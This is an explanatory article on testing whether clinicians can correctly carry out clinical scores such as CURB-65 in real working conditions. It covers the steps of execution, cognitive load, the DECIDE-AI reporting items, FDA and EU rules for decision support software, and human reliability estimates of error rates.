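# Testing whether clinicians can carry out a clinical decision procedure in real working conditions

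## What a decision procedure demands of the person using it

A clinical decision procedure is a set of explicit steps for turning facts about a patient into a risk level or an action. Doctors and nurses use such procedures to decide who needs a hospital bed, an X-ray or closer monitoring. Many are scores, in which each finding adds points and the total puts the patient in a risk band. A decision rule ties the result to an action, so a score with a threshold for action, such as "admit at three points or more", is also a decision rule.

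Researchers usually test a procedure by having a computer apply it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. This measures the procedure's retrospective accuracy. A procedure that predicts well on past records can still work badly on a ward, because people, unlike the computer, forget items, make addition errors and run short of time.

### Scoring one patient with CURB-65

The simplest scores give every item the same weight. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, define such a unit-weighted checklist by two numbers, N and M. M is the number of yes-or-no items. Each item that holds for the patient adds one point, and the user acts once the total reaches N:

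S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M, where each r is 1 or 0; act if S ≥ N.

CURB-65 has this form. Doctors use it for community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection that a person catches outside hospital, and its name spells out its items. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, gives one point for each of these:

- **C**onfusion: 8 or less on the abbreviated Mental Test (ten short questions), or new disorientation in person, place or time
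- **U**rea in the blood above 7 mmol/litre
- **R**espiratory rate of 30 breaths a minute or more
- **B**lood pressure that is low: systolic (the upper figure) under 90 mmHg, or diastolic (the lower figure) 60 or less
- Age **65** or more

A total of 0 or 1 means a low risk of death, under 3%, and suggests treatment at home. A total of 2 means a risk of 3% to 15%, with options ranging from a hospital-at-home service to a ward bed. A total of 3 or more means a risk above 15%, and NICE advises doctors to consider inpatient care.

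An invented patient, a woman of 65, comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever, and her X-ray shows pneumonia. She gets nine of the ten mental test questions right, so she scores 0 for confusion. Her urea is 6.4, which also scores 0. She takes 30 breaths a minute, which scores 1. Her blood pressure is 124/60, which scores 1 because of the diastolic figure, although the systolic figure is fine. Her age scores 1. Her total of 3 puts her at high risk, and the doctor should consider admitting her.

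Other scores give some variables more points than others. The Pneumonia Severity Index, an older alternative to CURB-65, combines 20 variables this way. *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a systematic review, cites an Australian survey in which most physicians could not calculate the index even approximately, though they calculated CURB-65 more accurately.

### The steps of execution

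Execution means carrying out the procedure for one patient, from finding the inputs to reading off the result. The doctor has to find each input, judge or look up the points, add them, and compare the total with the threshold. The doctor can also make mistakes before execution, in remembering that the procedure applies and recalling its items, and after it, in acting on the result.

Forgetting the score is the least visible failure, because it leaves no wrong number behind. In *An Audit Assessing Compliance With CURB-65*, Ramlogan, Basdeo and colleagues (2026) set out to check documentation of the score at a hospital in Trinidad and Tobago, because busy services often use and record it inconsistently. But a blank in the notes may mean either that the doctor never thought of the score or that they worked it out mentally and didn't write it down.

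Clinicians can also misremember a threshold slightly. *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio*, a research article from 2025, lists the items in its methods section as a respiratory rate "exceeding 30", a diastolic pressure under 60 and an age above 65, even though its authors had time to check the wording. With those thresholds, the woman in the example scores 0 instead of 3, and the advice changes from hospital admission to care at home. Few real patients sit on three boundaries at once, but one is enough to turn a 3 into a 2.

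Finding the inputs is often most of the work. Aakre, Dziadzko and colleagues (2017) counted 534 different variables across 168 published scores in *Automating Clinical Score Calculation within the Electronic Health Record*. About a quarter of the variables were examination findings and a fifth were clinical judgements, though a variable could be both. About 5% were themselves scores. For example, a doctor may have to give a ten-question test to score the confusion item in CURB-65. CURB-65 also includes urea, which requires a blood sample and a wait, so NICE recommends CRB65, a four-item version without urea, for general practice. The team that built CURB-65 left out albumin, a blood protein that strongly predicted death, because many hospitals could not routinely measure it, particularly out of hours.

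Judging the points looks trivial when every item is worth one. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue for unit weights on exactly this ground: terms such as +5 and −3 add mental arithmetic and may cause errors under time pressure. Yet difficulty can move from the weights into the items. Their method, AgentScore, uses a large language model to propose items and an ordinary program to test them on patient data. One of its checklists estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis and triggers at two points. Three of its four items concern FEV₁, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for someone like them:

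- a decline of 15% or more from the best value in five years
- a current value of 50% or less
- a current value of 30% or less

To score the decline item, the user must look through five years of results and do a subtraction or a division. A drop from 60% to 50% is ten percentage points, or about 17% of the earlier value, and the user needs to know which figure counts. A patient at 28% meets both of the other items and so reaches the threshold on a single measurement. A user who thinks those two items are alternatives, and ticks only the more severe one, may record a 1. This would be a missed alert, in which the recorded result fails to trigger action when the correct one would have. In a false alert, the recorded result triggers action when the correct one would not have.

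Adding up five one-point items is easy, but interpreting the total is harder for a doctor who uses both pneumonia scores, because a total of 1 means low risk on CURB65 and intermediate risk on CRB65.

The last step, acting, is hard to mark right or wrong. NICE tells doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement, and to weigh the patient's preferences, other illnesses, home and support when they choose a place of care. A doctor who scores a patient at 3 and then arranges care at home may have misread the band or may have made a sound decision. An evaluator cannot tell which from the place of care alone, and needs the written total as well.

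### What a high AUROC leaves out

Studies on past records mainly use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the procedure flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. The third, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Across eight prediction tasks, the AgentScore checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model with decimal weights.

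A program computes all three figures from a table of patient data, and in doing so replaces most of what a person would have to do:

| Step | What happens in a study on past records |
|---|---|
| Remembering that the procedure applies | The program scores every patient in the table |
| Recalling the items | The code contains the exact items and cut-offs |
| Finding the inputs | The values are already there; researchers fill in the gaps or drop the patient |
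| Judging the points | The code applies each cut-off the same way every time |
| Adding and comparing | The program makes no slips |
| Acting | Nobody acts, and the outcome is already known |

The figures include some bedside error. If nurses estimated breathing rates instead of counting them, those estimates are in the records and affect the AUROC. But the AUROC doesn't reflect anything a user would do after the measurements are recorded.

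An invented example illustrates the size of the gap. Of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 die. On past records, a score flags 80 of those 100, a sensitivity of 80%, and 270 of the 900 survivors, a specificity of 70%. Suppose that doctors on the ward forget the score for one patient in five, whatever the patient's condition, and make no other mistake. They flag 64 of the patients who die and 216 of the survivors. If a missing score counts as no alert, accuracy as executed, meaning the sensitivity and specificity of the results that users record, is 64% and 76%. Specificity rises because doctors don't flag survivors whose scores they forgot to work out. An evaluator who looked only at specificity would mistake the forgetting for an improvement. The forgetting doesn't change the AUROC reported in the original study.

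### Memory, load and the place of use

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. According to Greengrass (2026) in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a review of human limits in diagnosis, it can hold four or five items for 10 to 20 seconds, or longer if the person keeps rehearsing them. New information displaces old, so a colleague's question can make a clinician lose a half-finished total.

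Psychologists still dispute the exact capacity of working memory. In 1956, George Miller suggested about seven chunks, a chunk being anything a person remembers as one unit. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treated seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device and argued for three to five. Morra, Patella and Muscella, in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), compared two tasks used to support the rival figures and found estimates about one unit apart. They concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that in the lower-scoring task the mental operation itself takes up one unit. If they are right, keeping track of what to do uses some of the capacity needed to remember the material.

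The number of items alone does not determine whether a checklist or score fits into working memory. A practised doctor stores the items of CURB-65 in long-term memory and uses the acronym to recall them one at a time. Working memory has to hold the running total, the place in the list and the reading just fetched from a screen, along with whatever else the doctor is thinking about the patient. A short score whose inputs are scattered across several screens may therefore be harder to carry out than a longer one on a single printed form.

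Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory and attention. *A scoping review of cognitive load assessment tools suitable for clinicians* links overload, when the demand exceeds the person's capacity, to a higher risk of medical error. It also separates load caused by the task from load caused by the surroundings. A score's designer can cut items and simplify the arithmetic, but can do little about noise, a slow login or a second patient getting worse in the next bay. The same score may therefore be manageable in a clinic and too much in a resuscitation room.

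Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the field that studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and applies the findings to design. One of its concepts is context of use, which a usability standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1998) defined as the users, their tasks, their equipment, and the physical and social environment. A later draft standard, which iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO 25063* summarises, adds the users' goals and resources. For a clinical score, time matters as much as any of these. The claim "Doctors can use CURB-65" is therefore incomplete until someone states which doctors, what equipment they have, where they are, and how much time they have.

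### Three questions and the stages of evaluation

An evaluator needs to ask separately whether the procedure predicts the outcome, whether people can carry it out in real working conditions, and whether using it helps patients.

Whether a score is accurate, whether staff can carry it out, and whether using it helps patients are separate questions. Staff may execute an accurate score flawlessly and still change nothing, because they had already spotted the sickest patients or because the action that follows does not work. The AgentScore paper addresses execution only indirectly. It requires that a person can work out a deployable score by hand at the point of care. The team asked 18 clinicians to compare its checklists with scores that use unequal weights, assuming both predicted equally well. In 71% of the comparisons, they judged the checklist easier to apply at the bedside. This is useful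 evidence of what clinicians prefer but weak evidence of what they can do, since they scored no patients and so produced no totals to check. The paper presents the checklists as candidates for prospective validation and says they are not for clinical use.

Evidence of benefit to patients is even scarcer, at least for software. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI devices with US authorization had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

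Evaluation usually moves from settings where mistakes can't harm anyone to settings where they can. It starts with past records, which can show that a procedure is not worth pursuing. Many AI tools then go through a silent trial, which Tikhomirov and colleagues describe in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) as testing a model prospectively in its intended setting without affecting care. They find that silent trials have received less attention than the stages before and after them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the leader of a project writing guidance on silent trials wants them to become mandatory.

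Silent running suits software better than it suits a score that people work out themselves. A program can compute a result and hide it while the evaluator checks whether the inputs arrive complete and in time. When doctors work out the score, the result can't be hidden from them. A research nurse can do the scoring instead, but the evaluator is then testing someone without the treating doctor's workload.

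Simulation, which here means real staff working on invented patients, on paper or with a mannequin, fills part of this gap. The evaluator knows the correct total for each case and can trace an error to the step where it occurred. The setting can include a time limit or a ringing phone. However, it is very hard to test whether participants would remember that the score exists, because giving them a scoring form reminds them.

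Only live evaluation, in which the decisions affect real patients, combines all the steps. It normally starts small, while the designers can still change the form or the training. A larger trial can then compare care with and without the procedure to test whether patients do better with it. Monitoring continues after adoption because new staff arrive without the training and laboratories change their reporting units. If a hospital switches its urea reports from mmol/litre to mg/dL, a doctor who still uses 7 as the cut-off will give almost every patient the point for urea.

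## What guidance asks an evaluation to show

No single document sets out how to test whether clinicians can carry out a decision procedure. The closest guidance deals with software and may not cover a score printed on a card. Researchers and journal editors write reporting guidelines, which list what a published study should contain. Regulators write device rules, which set what a manufacturer has to show before it sells a product.

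### An expert consensus on early live studies

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small live evaluations of AI-based clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations). Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, saw a gap between the guidelines for testing a model on existing data and those for large trials. They compare the missing stage to the early phases of drug testing, when researchers check safety and performance in a few patients before an efficacy trial.

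The team used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals, see how the group rated them, and then rate again. It began with 54 candidate items drawn from published studies and expert opinion. In the first round, 123 experts scored each item from 1 to 9 for importance and answered four open questions, producing nearly 44,000 words of comments and 64 proposals for new items. The team revised the list, and 138 experts rated it in a second round. Sixteen people then met online in June 2021 and voted anonymously, keeping an item only if at least 80% of voters agreed. The final checklist has 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 parts, and 10 that apply to almost any study.

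The 151 experts who took part came from 18 countries and included human factors specialists, regulators and patient representatives. They broadly agreed on what readers need to know, though the panel was weighted towards Europe, especially the United Kingdom. Their agreement is not evidence that studies which follow the list turn out better, and Vasey and colleagues say the guideline's effect on reporting still needs to be assessed.

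The group put users at the centre mainly because most clinical AI advises a person who then decides, so what happens to the patient depends on that person and the workplace as well as on the algorithm. The group therefore agreed to treat users as study participants in their own right, whom researchers recruit, describe and collect data about. An experienced consultant and a doctor in her first week may get different results from the same tool, and a study that describes only the patients can't show this.

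Some experts thought human factors belonged in a separate, earlier report, because developers ought to study them before a tool reaches patients. The group agreed that early testing helps, but held that even good work before live use will not reliably find every problem that appears in live use. For example, a doctor using CURB-65, the five-item pneumonia score, in a simulation gets the urea result along with everything else. On a ward, the result may arrive an hour later, when a different doctor has taken over and doesn't know that the score is missing an item. Patients can also differ from those in the data used to build a model, which changes how well it predicts.

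Vasey and colleagues do not require everything that a large trial would need. They make a comparison group optional, since a small study rarely has enough participants to prove a benefit. They also let developers change the tool during the study, provided that they do so safely and report each change and what followed. This stage is therefore a good time for an evaluator of a score to reword an ambiguous item or move a box on the form.

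### The items that bear on execution

About half of the AI-specific items concern what users do. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary CURB-65 calculator on a hospital ward. The calculator contains no AI, but it raises the same questions.

| Item | What authors should report | For a CURB-65 calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 3b, users | How the team recruited users, whom it excluded and how it chose their number | Did keen volunteers use it, or everyone on the night rota? |
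| 3c, training | What the team did to familiarise users with the system | Did doctors practise on sample cases, and how long before? |
| 4b, inputs | Where the data came from, how they got into the system, and what the team did about missing or poor data | Who types in the breathing rate? What appears while the urea is pending? |
| 5b, workflow | When in the course of care people used the system, and who made the final decision | Did doctors work out the score before or after deciding to admit? |
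| 7, human factors methods | The tools or frameworks, the situations studied and the users involved | Did researchers watch doctors at work or only send a questionnaire? |
| 10a, exposure and adherence | How often people used the system, and whether they used it as intended | How many of the eligible patients got a score? |
| 13a, errors | Significant errors by the software, the hardware or the users, with their rate, apparent causes and effects on care | How many recorded totals were wrong, and why? |
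| 14a, usability | Results of a usability evaluation that follows a recognised standard or framework | Could doctors finish the task correctly in the time they had? |
| 14b, learning curves | How performance changed as users gained experience | Did mistakes fall between a doctor's first ten patients and the next ten? |

Items 10a and 13a matter most for accuracy as executed. Item 10a gives the denominator, which is the number of patients who should have had a score. Without it, a list of completed scores would not show that doctors forgot the score for one patient in five. Item 13a covers what went wrong when doctors did remember to use the score.

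The word "significant" in item 13a gives authors some discretion over which errors they report. Under item 6a, they should say how they defined and identified errors, but they choose the definition. A team that counts only errors that harmed someone could truthfully report none, even if a tenth of its totals were wrong. A stricter approach is to have a second person work out every score independently from the same facts, count every difference, and separately count those that put the two scores on opposite sides of the threshold for action. This takes staff time, but without it a study mostly finds mistakes that users noticed themselves.

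The guideline covers disagreement with the software separately, in item 12. Authors report how often users departed from a recommendation and why, which helps to distinguish a deliberate decision from a misread score.

Learning curves usually get too little attention. A six-month study's average mixes clinicians' clumsy first attempts with their practised later ones. A hospital whose junior doctors rotate every few months always has beginners, so the early part of the curve may predict its error rate better than the average does.

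### What DECIDE-AI leaves open

DECIDE-AI governs what authors report, not how they conduct their studies. A team that never studied learning curves can satisfy item 14b by saying so and giving a reason, and a study could report a very high rate of user error and still comply fully. The EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, lists no later version and warns that such guidelines are "neither design nor quality appraisal tools".

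Vasey and colleagues' guidance does not cover interpretability (how far a user can understand why the system gave its answer) or the user's trust in the system, though many people would expect both. They thought trust important, because it affects how much a recommendation sways the final decision, and it changes as people see the system succeed and fail. But they found no accepted way to measure either one in clinical AI. Some experts also argued that an output may be clinically useful whether or not anyone can interpret it. Vasey and colleagues attribute the omission to the caution of consensus methods, which keep only what nearly everyone accepts. An evaluator can partly make up for it by measuring behaviour, such as how often users follow a wrong recommendation.

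Researchers have been slow to report the items about users. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found six studies that had tested such tools in clinical settings against a control group or usual care. The studies met a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. Only one described its users, and none reported whether any errors had arisen from the model, the equipment or the people. In one hospital only a quarter of intensive care doctors said they regularly used the tool, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor result is due to the model or to doctors not using it.

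*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of glaucoma software. The studies reported 85% of the generic items in the DECIDE-AI guideline and 30% of the AI-specific ones, and none cited the guideline. These figures overstate the researchers' negligence. Nine of the 19 papers came out before DECIDE-AI, as did half of the six in the other review. The glaucoma review also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given consent, which could let in studies where the software never influenced anyone's care. Still, the gap between 85% and 30% suggests that reporting is weakest on the AI-specific items.

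### When decision support counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a legal question: whether the software is a medical device at all. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of the definition. Officials set out their reading of that law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document dated 29 January. Software escapes device regulation under this provision only if it meets all four of these criteria:

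1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood pressure reading or a laboratory result.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
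4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

A CURB-65 calculator into which a doctor types five findings does well on the first two criteria. The agency treats a single reading as medical information and a continuous stream of readings from a monitor as a pattern. The doctor can also easily check the calculator's reasoning by adding the points by hand. It is less clear whether the calculator meets the criterion about time.

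FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, explaining in plain language how to obtain each input, describing how they built and validated the algorithm, and showing when data are missing. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion even if developers do all this, because the user "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to check the reasoning behind the recommendation. The exemption depends on the clinician's own review, and a clinician who has no time for that must rely on the software. The software therefore has to be safe to rely on, so FDA regulates it as a device.

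The rest of the agency's reasoning rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The agency distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no prompt appeared. It holds that urgency makes the bias worse, citing one paper from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The claim is plausible, but the agency applies it to a whole class of software without setting a number of minutes or asking how long clinicians need to check a particular tool.

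In the FDA's examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid active enforcement, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours remains a device under full oversight. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, also lists as devices a sepsis alarm and an algorithm that uses a radiologist's reported findings and other facts recorded at admission to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The stroke algorithm is similar to a bedside score, since people supply the findings and the algorithm combines them. Software that offers guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms is not a device, as long as it meets the fourth criterion. A CURB-65 calculator in an emergency department lies somewhere between these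 cases, and the examples don't settle whether it is a device.

In its only sentence on usability testing, FDA writes that in some cases "developers may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It doesn't say how many users to test, in what setting, or what result would be good enough. Such a test would aim only to learn whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor who understands exactly how CURB-65 works can still make an error in using it, such as entering yesterday's urea result.

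### What changed from the 2022 version

The FDA published the previous version of the guidance on 28 September 2022. The law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, describes the new version as more detailed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the four criteria remain. The FDA's interpretation of them has changed, and two of the changes affect scores.

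In 2022, the agency regarded a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that produced one failed the third criterion. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its first example is a cardiovascular risk predictor.

The other change concerns urgency, which in 2022 also counted against software under the third criterion. On 6 January 2026, the agency moved urgency to the fourth criterion. On 29 January, according to the history note in Innolitics, it deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The revision is incomplete because several examples still cite both criteria.

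Commentators disagree about how much the updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, calls them incremental, while Medmarc's title calls them an overhaul. For someone turning a published score into an app, the change is substantial. Many calculators that would have counted as regulated devices in 2022 can probably now reach clinicians without a submission to the agency, and so without any user testing it might have required. Calculators for urgent decisions still need a submission.

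### Human factors validation

Software that remains a device may have to go through human factors validation, the part of the rules closest to a test of execution. FDA's main text on the subject, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), is final and now dated August 2026. It covers the user, the use and the place of use together, which amounts to covering the context of use.

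The process begins with critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. In its slides on the 2016 edition, FDA counts failing to perform a task as a mistake, as well as performing it wrongly. Forgetting to score a patient can therefore be a critical failure, just as adding up the score wrongly can. For a CURB-65 calculator, entering the breathing rate and reading off the risk band would probably be critical tasks, and printing the result would not.

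The Digital Medicine Society's *Human Factors Considerations* describes the next steps. The manufacturer tries out early versions with users while it can still change the design. It removes hazards through design where possible, then adds protections such as alarms, and uses instructions and training last because they are the weakest remedy. Finally, it runs a validation test in which representative users work with the product under simulated real-world conditions. For the calculator, representative users would mean the junior doctors who will use it at night, not the engineers who built it or the consultants who advised them.

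The international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, takes much the same approach. It uses the term "hazard-related use scenarios" where the US agency uses "critical tasks", and "summative evaluation" where the agency uses "validation". The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists the 2015 edition as a standard the agency recognises.

Manufacturers long had trouble telling when they had to submit test results. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, says this was especially unclear for 510(k) submissions, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's final guidance of 29 May 2026, which replaced a 2022 draft, sorts submissions by risk. Manufacturers submit validation results for Category 3, but for Category 2 they can instead explain why the product has no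 critical tasks.

The final version also adds a decision point based on the interface's complexity, its history, and existing risk controls, according to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026). These criteria make sense for a familiar infusion pump but fit scores less well, because a form with five boxes looks simple even when one box stands for a ten-question mental test.

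A validation test also answers a different question from the one an evaluator of a score needs answered. The 2016 edition suggested at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Suppose that users make a certain error in one execution out of 20, and that each participant carries out the task once. The chance that nobody in a group of 15 makes the error is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so the test would miss it almost half the time. Looked at the other way, if none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit with 95% confidence, from 1 − 0.05^(1/15)). Small tests of this kind are good at revealing why people go wrong, because the evaluator watches each failure and asks about it afterwards. They are far too small to estimate the sensitivity of a score as executed.

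### Prediction studies, trials and the EU's AI Act

Most new scores first appear in a prediction study, and the guidance for those studies includes little about users. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, authors should state what expertise users need, whether users will have to handle the input data, and what to do when an input is poor or missing. Authors can write these statements of intent without watching anyone use the model. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge the quality and risk of bias of such studies in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. A study can do well in all four even if no clinician has ever calculated the score.

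In their overview of AI reporting guidelines, Vasey and colleagues describe STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, as concerned with accuracy and its counterpart for prediction models as concerned with model performance. Guidance considers users again at the stage of randomised trials, when a design fault is expensive to fix. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* summarises the CONSORT-AI guideline as covering human–AI interaction, the skills users need and the analysis of error cases.

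FUTURE-AI, a 2025 consensus guideline on trustworthy AI in health care, goes beyond the reporting guidelines by advising developers on what to do. Under usability, one of its six principles, it recommends that developers define users' needs, provide training, and evaluate the experience of users who were not involved in development. However, it does not specify a measure of execution errors, and a good user experience is weak evidence that people use a tool correctly.

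The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, while the other texts in this group are advice. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law, and the duties on them take effect in stages. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. But the article doesn't prescribe a study in which typical users show that they can do these things during a normal shift, and it sets no acceptable rate of failure.

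### Scores with no software

The FDA's criteria for decision support all apply to software functions. A CURB-65 card in a doctor's pocket contains no software and is in practice closer to a textbook page than to a product a regulator would review, so it may well fall outside device rules. Neither DECIDE-AI nor the EU's AI Act covers the card, because it is not an AI system.

The same probably holds for a checklist that a language model helped to write. AgentScore, for example, uses the language model only before the first patient arrives, and ward staff receive a few lines of text with a threshold. TRIPOD+AI would apply to the paper that reports how well the checklist predicts, but nothing in these texts clearly requires anyone to then test whether nurses can carry out the checklist.

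Suppose a hospital wants to catch sepsis early and can either install an alarm or hand out a card with the same thresholds. The alarm is a device, so its maker may have to test it with representative users. The card may need no test at all, even though using it takes more work, since the nurse has to remember it, find the readings and add the points under the same time pressure. The difference arises because regulators control products, and most of the work of using a paper score happens in someone's head.

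An evaluator of a paper score can still borrow from both sets of guidance. Device rules provide the list of critical tasks and the requirement to test typical users in a realistic setting. DECIDE-AI provides a list of what to record: who the users were, what training they had, how many eligible patients went unscored, and what each error led to. None of these texts sets a pass mark, so someone has to decide how many missed alerts are too many for the condition in question, preferably before the results are in.

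## Mapping the steps and predicting where errors will occur

An evaluator can find many of a procedure's weak points before recruiting any doctors by writing down exactly what a user has to do. This is nearly always worth an afternoon. Estimates of how often each step will go wrong are less reliable, because most published error rates come from other industries, such as nuclear power.

### Writing down the task

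The description starts with the context of use, including which inputs the users can get. In an invented example for CURB-65, a first-year doctor is working alone on a night shift in an emergency department. She has about three minutes for the score, a shared computer for blood results and a paper chart for the rest. The urea result takes an hour, which is already a problem because she can't finish the score in one go and needs a way to remember to come back to it.

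A task analysis then breaks the procedure into steps. In a hierarchical task analysis, the analyst splits the goal into subgoals, splits those again, and notes the order in which people do them. Reddy, Byrne and colleagues (2020), in *The application of human reliability analysis to three critical care procedures*, did this for three intensive care procedures, including rapid-sequence intubation, in which staff sedate a patient and quickly put in a breathing tube. A score needs the same analysis, even though most of its steps are mental. The analyst can reasonably stop splitting when a checker could mark each step right or wrong.

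| Part of CURB-65 | What the doctor looks up | What the doctor decides | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Score on the ten-question mental test | 8 or less? | Skips the test and goes by impression |
| Urea | Latest blood result | Above 7? | Uses yesterday's result, or counts a pending one as normal |
| Respiratory rate | Breaths in a minute | 30 or more? | Copies an estimate from the chart |
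| Blood pressure | Systolic and diastolic figures | Systolic under 90, or diastolic 60 or less? | Stops after a normal systolic figure |
| Age | Age in years | 65 or more? | Remembers the item as "over 65" |
| Total | The five points | Do they add up to 3 or more? | Loses count, or uses the risk bands for CRB65 |

The doctor looks up six values, compares each with a cut-off, does four additions and compares the total with 3. That makes 17 steps for a five-item score, not counting the ten questions in the mental test.

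The analyst next asks what would happen if the user skipped a step, did it too early, misread the value or took it from the wrong patient's record. The consequences depend on how close the patient's score is to the threshold. If a doctor overlooks the diastolic figure for a patient whose correct total is 3, the recorded total is 2 and the alert is missed. If the correct total is 5, the same slip gives a 4 and the advice doesn't change. Watching two or three doctors use the score also helps, because people take shortcuts that the published instructions don't mention.

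### Borrowing error rates from other industries

Human reliability analysis is a family of engineering methods for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes in a task. Three of the best known are THERP (the technique for human error-rate prediction), HEART (the human error assessment and reduction technique) and SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants. Each starts from a nominal error probability, meaning the chance of a mistake in ordinary conditions, and multiplies it by factors for bad conditions such as a shortage of time. These are some of the published values closest to the work of scoring a patient:

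| Method | Nominal error probability | Factor for pressure |
|---|---|---|
| THERP, 1983 | 0.001 for reading a digital display; 0.01 for simple arithmetic | In step-by-step work under a heavy load, 2 for a skilled worker and 4 for a novice |
| HEART, 1980s | 0.02 for a routine, practised, rapid task; 0.09 for a fairly simple task done fast or with scant attention | Up to 11 for a shortage of time |
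| SPAR-H, 2005 | 0.001 for an action; 0.01 for a diagnosis | 10 if there is barely enough time; failure is certain if there is not enough |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a step-by-step guide to SPAR-H. The analyst classes each step as a diagnosis, an action or both, rates the working conditions, multiplies a base error probability by factors for those conditions, and then adjusts for dependence between steps. When a clinician works out a patient's score, adding a point would be an action, while deciding whether the patient is confused would be closer to a diagnosis.

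HEART leaves more to the analyst. According to *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach*, it offers eight generic task types plus a miscellaneous one, and 38 error-producing conditions. The analyst also judges how much of each condition's full effect applies, as a proportion between 0 and 1. For each condition, the calculation is

new probability = old probability × [(factor − 1) × proportion + 1].

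Suppose an analyst treats working out CURB-65 as a routine task, with a nominal error probability of 0.02, and judges that a fifth of the full effect of time shortage applies. The multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so the estimated error probability is 0.06. A colleague who puts the proportion at three-fifths gets a multiplier of 7 and an estimate of 0.14. A third analyst agrees with the first about time but thinks doctors give the score scant attention, so starts from 0.09 and gets 0.27. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, single out the experts' choice of proportions as a source of uncertainty and propose a version of the method that accounts for how confident the experts are.

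Little evidence from health care supports these numbers. HEART's values come from fields such as nuclear plants, shipping and chemical tankers. Lyons, Adams and colleagues described the use of human reliability analysis in health care as rare, although other industries had long accepted it. Researchers have since applied it to radiotherapy and to giving drugs, but applying a method to a hospital task doesn't show that its error rates are accurate for that task. Sujan, Embrey and Huang (2020), in *On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare*, think it can be useful if clinicians and patients take part, and want rigorous evaluation of whether it is worth the cost.

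There is some evidence that the methods work in general. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, which applies HEART to drug administration, cites a study in which Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART, THERP and a third method. The estimates correlated with known error rates, and on average 72% of them were precise, meaning within a factor of ten of the true value. If doctors really make a mistake in 2% of steps, estimates of 0.2% and 20% would both count as precise. Over nine steps, the first estimate predicts a wrong total for 2% of patients and the second for 87%.

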